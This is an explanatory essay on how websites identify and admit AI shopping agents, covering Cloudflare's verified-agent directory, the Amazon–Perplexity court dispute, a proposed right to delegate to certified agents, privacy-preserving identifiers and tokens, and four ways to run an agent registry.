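Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026). It has long kept a list of "verified bots", such as search engine crawlers. In August 2025 it added a category of "signed agents", which sign their requests and mostly take directions from end users. The first were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser, according to Lee's *The age of agents*. Cloudflare added its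 own remote browser to the category the same day.

Cloudflare's *Verified bots* explains that the company merged the two categories on 1 July 2026. It now labels each entry "direct" if only the operator can use the bot, or "intermediary" if many people can. A shopping agent would be an intermediary. Laxman, in *BotBase for Operators*, describes how an agent gets in:

1. The operator fills in a form that covers who runs the agent, what it does, how it uses what it reads and how it proves its identity.
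2. Cloudflare's software looks for duplicates and tests the proof of identity, for example by validating a signature.
3. An agent that passes can enter the directory straight away, and staff look at the doubtful cases.
4. If Cloudflare rejects the agent, it tells the operator why, and the operator can try again.

Until 28 August 2026, staff judged every submission against an internal rubric. Operators complained that the process was a "black box" and that they had no way to follow their applications. Yearly submissions had grown about sevenfold since 2023, and there were too many to review by hand.

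Verified status also depends on conduct. A bot must keep to reasonable request rates, obey robots.txt (a file in which a website's owner lists what bots may fetch) and not have been caught evading owners' wishes. The automatic checks that Laxman describes cover identity, so Cloudflare presumably judges conduct from the traffic it sees. Cloudflare can remove one bot for a breach. It may also revoke the status of everything an organisation runs if the organisation repeatedly breaks the rules, or follows them with one bot while breaking them with another. The policy doesn't mention any way to appeal.

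### Is Cloudflare a gatekeeper?

In 2025, the website Agent Community objected that Cloudflare had added a centralised, curated approval programme to an open method of signing requests. It accepted that the programme was useful quality control for Cloudflare's customers, but called it gatekeeping for the wider web. One of its complaints was that agents needed a minimum amount of traffic. An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, which a new agent would struggle to reach if websites turned away unlisted agents. The current policy no longer mentions a minimum.

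Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* similarly criticizes Cloudflare's blocking of AI crawlers, warning that large companies could pay for access while researchers and small start-ups lose it. Shopping agents fetch far fewer pages than crawlers, but their smaller developers have the same problem because they can't negotiate with thousands of websites one by one.

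Cloudflare says nobody has to use its list. In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Galilee, Papper and Galloni point out that anyone can implement the standards involved and that website owners choose their own identity providers. They describe Cloudflare as "one option, not the whole stack" and say its own products get no privileged access. Cloudflare has also proposed a simple registry format, a list of the web addresses of agents' keys. Anyone could write such a list and any website could import it, so many curators could compete. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* (2025) lists Vercel, Shopify and Visa among the companies that have implemented the signing method.

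This answers the complaint about signatures better than the complaint about the list. An agent that Cloudflare rejects can still sign its requests, but Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default, so an airline that wants to admit the agent has to change a setting. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has also blocked agents by default on pages with advertising on websites that newly join its network. Verified status used to let a bot through automatically, but The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* reports that access now depends on the bot's category.

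Defaults matter because most website owners seem to keep them. PPC Land reports that in June 2024, AI bots visited about 39% of the top million websites on Cloudflare's network, and only about 3% blocked or challenged them. Some owners no doubt welcomed the bots, but it is unlikely that nearly all owners had considered whether to block them. Web certificates are also an open standard, yet four browser makers can still put a certificate authority out of business.

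These facts show that Cloudflare has power, but they don't show that it has abused it. Outsiders could judge more easily whether it has if Cloudflare published its refusals and removals with reasons, and let owners import someone else's list as easily as they use Cloudflare's.

### When a shop turns away its rivals

A shop has stronger motives than Cloudflare to exclude agents. An agent that compares prices may send the customer elsewhere, and one that skips advertisements costs the shop money even when it buys there. The best-known court case is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user.

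Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) gives the history of Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over Comet. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. It won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. Perplexity appealed, arguing that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026).

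On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction. Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, and the user's own browser then contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers and the assistant was only a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith's view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", and reports that the court rejected another Amazon request in September.

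Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Muse, and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that did not match what its own servers did. The accusation could matter a great deal because the decision relied on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon directly. An agent that works from its operator's cloud browser might not get the same protection.

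The ruling also does not oblige Amazon to admit anyone. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, a footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. A contract can be enough to keep a company out. The data company hiQ won a ruling against LinkedIn under the same anti-hacking law, but a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon might now bring claims against Perplexity's users.

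A price-comparison agent that declares itself to Amazon gets blocked, so it has a reason to stay hidden, although identity schemes are based on the assumption that an honest agent gains by declaring itself. But under Cloudflare's rules, a bot that evades a site owner's wishes can lose its verified status. If a large shop behind Cloudflare banned comparison agents, the operator of an agent caught ignoring the ban could lose recognition on a fifth of the web. An agent that obeyed would keep its status but could no longer compare that shop's prices.

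### A right to send an agent

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose a way to limit such exclusion. They ask who should decide whether a person may use an agent for things the person is already allowed to do by hand, and consider three answers: the platform, the user, or the user as long as the agent meets certified standards.

The model has three parties: a user, an agent's developer and a platform. The developer must spend money adapting its agent to the platform before knowing what terms the platform will offer. The three then divide the gains according to the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which they could join the deal.

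Suppose, for illustration, that the agent creates gains of 90 million euros if the user, developer and platform all cooperate, and 60 million if the user and developer go ahead without the platform's help. No other combination creates anything. If the platform can block the agent, the 60 million also falls to zero.

| Share of the gains, in millions of euros | Platform can block the agent | User has a right to use the agent |
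|---|---|---|
| User | 30 | 40 |
| Developer | 30 | 40 |
| Platform | 30 | 10 |

If adapting the agent costs 35 million, the developer will do it only when the user has the right to use the agent. Otherwise the developer expects to spend 35 million and get back 30 million, so it never builds an agent that would have been worth 90 million. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Giving users an unconditional right causes a different problem, because the developer doesn't bear all the harm its agent does. Heavy automated traffic may slow the website for everyone else. In a messaging app, an agent reads messages from the user's friends, who never agreed to it. Zhang and Xu illustrate this with a dispute between the Chinese messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao, and think platforms deserve more control in messaging than in shopping.

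Under the proposed compromise, a platform could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but could still refuse an uncertified one. A certified agent could do only what the user's account allows, and it could not bypass CAPTCHAs, payment security or other access controls. The table applies the proposal's main requirements to the shopping agent.

| Requirement | What the shopping agent would have to do | How hard is it to check? |
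|---|---|---|
| Explicit authorisation | Show that the traveller approved the task | Easy, with a signed grant |
| Revocability | Stop when the traveller withdraws permission | Easy to test |
| Auditability | Keep records that an auditor can inspect | Fairly easy, if the records are complete |
| Rate limits | Send no more requests than the airline allows | Easy, since the airline can count them |
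| Data minimisation | Collect only what the task needs | Hard, since the data may go to the operator's servers |
| Risk mitigation | Guard against hijacking, fraud and similar harms | Hard, since tests miss rare failures and new attacks |

Comet shows why data minimisation is difficult. The assistant may need only the price from an order page, but a screenshot may also contain the customer's address and past purchases, and Amazon can't see what happens to the image afterwards.

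Certification does better in Zhang and Xu's simulations, but they chose the values to illustrate the mechanism and don't present them as estimates of any real dispute. The hold-up argument is sound, but it is not known how much platforms' bans have actually discouraged investment. The proposal also gives the certifier the platform's power to exclude agents. That is an improvement only if the certifier charges fees that a small developer can afford and doesn't compete with the agents it judges.

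### What an identifier gives away

Suppose in one week the traveller's agent books a flight to Lisbon, looks up cancer clinics there, asks an insurer about treatment abroad and drafts a request for leave. Each website learns only one of these facts, but if the agent uses the same identifier everywhere, anyone who combines the websites' records can work out why the traveller is going. This could be the websites themselves, if they pool their records, or a single company that filters traffic for all of them.

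The risk of tracking depends on how many people share an identifier. A website learns little about any one person from a key that a shopping platform uses for all 100,000 of its customers. But platforms and websites have reasons to want keys that cover fewer people. Amazon, whose AgentCore service hosts agents for other businesses, wanted each business to sign with its own key so that websites could tell them apart. Cloudflare stresses that this doesn't identify individual users, though a key used by a firm of three people comes close. Cloudflare is also experimenting with passing on information about the end user behind an intermediary. An airline could then block one abusive customer without blocking the whole platform, but it could also recognise the platform's other customers more easily.

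Pairwise identifiers let each website recognise a returning agent without letting websites compare notes. The agent's software keeps one secret and computes a different identifier for every website:

identifier = H(secret, website's domain)

A traveller's agent can give each website a different identifier by hashing a secret together with the website's name. An airline then sees the same identifier on every visit, while a clinic sees another, and neither can connect the two without the secret. The agent also needs a separate key pair for each website, because a shared public key would itself be an identifier. The websites can still link the visits if the agent gives both the same email address or card number. If the platform keeps the secret, it can also track the traveller across all these websites.

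Selective disclosure limits what the agent reveals about the traveller. A hotel may need to know that a guest is over 18, but not the guest's address or date of birth. The credential's issuer adds a random number to each claim, hashes each result and signs the list of hashes. The agent shows the hotel only the claim "over 18" and its random number. The hotel computes the hash and checks that it is on the signed list. Without the random numbers, the hotel could discover the hidden date of birth by hashing all of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century and checking which hash was on the list.

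Two hotels could still notice that they had received the same signature. An issuer can prevent this by giving the agent a batch of credentials to use once each. The agent can also give a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid signature, without showing the signature.

Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify are designing a similar system, called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), for ordinary web visits. A website that already knows a customer would issue anonymous tokens, and the customer or an authorised agent could present one elsewhere as evidence that they are legitimate. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* reports that the group plans to submit the design for standardisation. The design builds on Privacy Pass, which helped users of the anonymous Tor browser avoid constant CAPTCHAs, according to Belshaw's *Anonymous credentials for the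 web (no, not those kind)*.

Anonymous tokens protect privacy but don't spread power more widely. Each website still has to decide whose tokens to accept, and will probably choose a few large issuers. rud.is' *PACT* (2026) warns that Tor users, archives, security researchers and alternative browsers could lose access because no issuer knows them. It also predicts that people will collect and resell tokens. The likely fix, tying tokens to approved hardware, would exclude still more people.

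### Finding the culprit afterwards

The better an agent hides its traveller's identity, the harder it is to find the traveller after something goes wrong. When a subagent put holds on 40 seats, the airline wanted to know whether the holds had one source. With single-use anonymous tokens, it couldn't tell whether one customer had placed all 40 or 40 customers had placed one each.

| What the agent presents | Can the airline recognise it next time? | Can two websites link its visits? | Can an investigator find the traveller? |
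|---|---|---|---|
| One identifier everywhere | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a registry connects it to a name |
| A pairwise identifier | Yes | Not from the identifier | Only with help from whoever can connect it to a name |
| A single-use anonymous token | No | No | Not from the token |

Pairwise identifiers are often a good compromise. The airline can ban the agent that blocked its seats without knowing whose it is. For serious harm, an intermediary could hold the traveller's name and release it after a valid legal claim, as Chan and colleagues suggested. But the intermediary, or anyone who broke into its computers, could then identify every traveller. Encrypting the names and dividing the decryption key between two organisations would make abuse harder, since both would have to agree to each request.

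Limits can also make tracing less necessary. If an issuer gave each customer five tokens a day for holding seats, an anonymous customer could block at most five seats a day. This works for small, countable harms, but someone whose private messages an agent had published would still need to know whom to sue for compensation.

### Four ways to run a registry

| | Who can refuse an agent? | Who can revoke its registration? | Who can observe it? | Who pays? |
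|---|---|---|---|---|
| One public registry | The registry, with no alternative to turn to | The registry or a court | The registry, if websites consult it on each visit | Taxpayers or registrants |
| Competing commercial issuers | Each issuer, though the operator can try another | The issuer | The issuer, if websites consult it, and any company that filters the traffic | Operators or websites |
| A federation | The member that receives the application | That member, and the federation can expel the member | Mainly the agent's own member | Members, who may pass on the cost |
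| A blockchain | Nobody, at entry | Usually only the agent's owner | Everyone, permanently | Registrants, through network fees |

In all four, a website can still refuse an agent that the registry accepts.

The entries for a single public registry are based mostly on proposed designs, because Estonia's register needs a law that parliament hasn't passed. Under Drake's worldwide registry, for example, the owner of a wrongly enrolled security chip would have no other registry to turn to. A public body would at least be easier to challenge in court than a private company. Agents could carry a short-lived signed statement that websites check without contacting the registry, so the registry wouldn't see every website an agent visits.

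The evidence about commercial issuers is much better, because they have issued web certificates for decades. An operator that one issuer refuses can usually find another, which protects honest newcomers but also helps careless operators. An issuer's incentives also depend on who pays it. Certificate authorities earn money from applicants and so have a reason to admit them, as Symantec's record suggests. Cloudflare's main customers are websites, which gives it a reason to be strict and less reason to hear a rejected operator's complaint.

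GLEIF's network of authorised issuers is close to a federation, but it covers only organisations, and its use for agents is still a proposal. A federation's openness also depends on its rules for admitting members. If existing members decide who joins, they can keep out a cheaper competitor.

The clearest data comes from blockchain registries. Nobody could refuse an agent entry to ERC-8004, and most of its entries turned out to be empty. Open entry didn't prevent concentration, since a single account registered thousands of agents. A public ledger is the worst of the four for privacy, because anyone can follow an agent's reviews and payments, and nobody can erase them. Airlines that used such a registry would need someone to filter it, and the supplier of the most popular filter would have much the same power as Cloudflare.

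For shopping agents, a federation with several competing issuers is probably the best of these, if refused operators can appeal to someone other than the issuer that refused them. It would not help a comparison agent that a shop bans by name. That agent would need a right of access like the one Zhang and Xu propose, or a competition authority willing to act.
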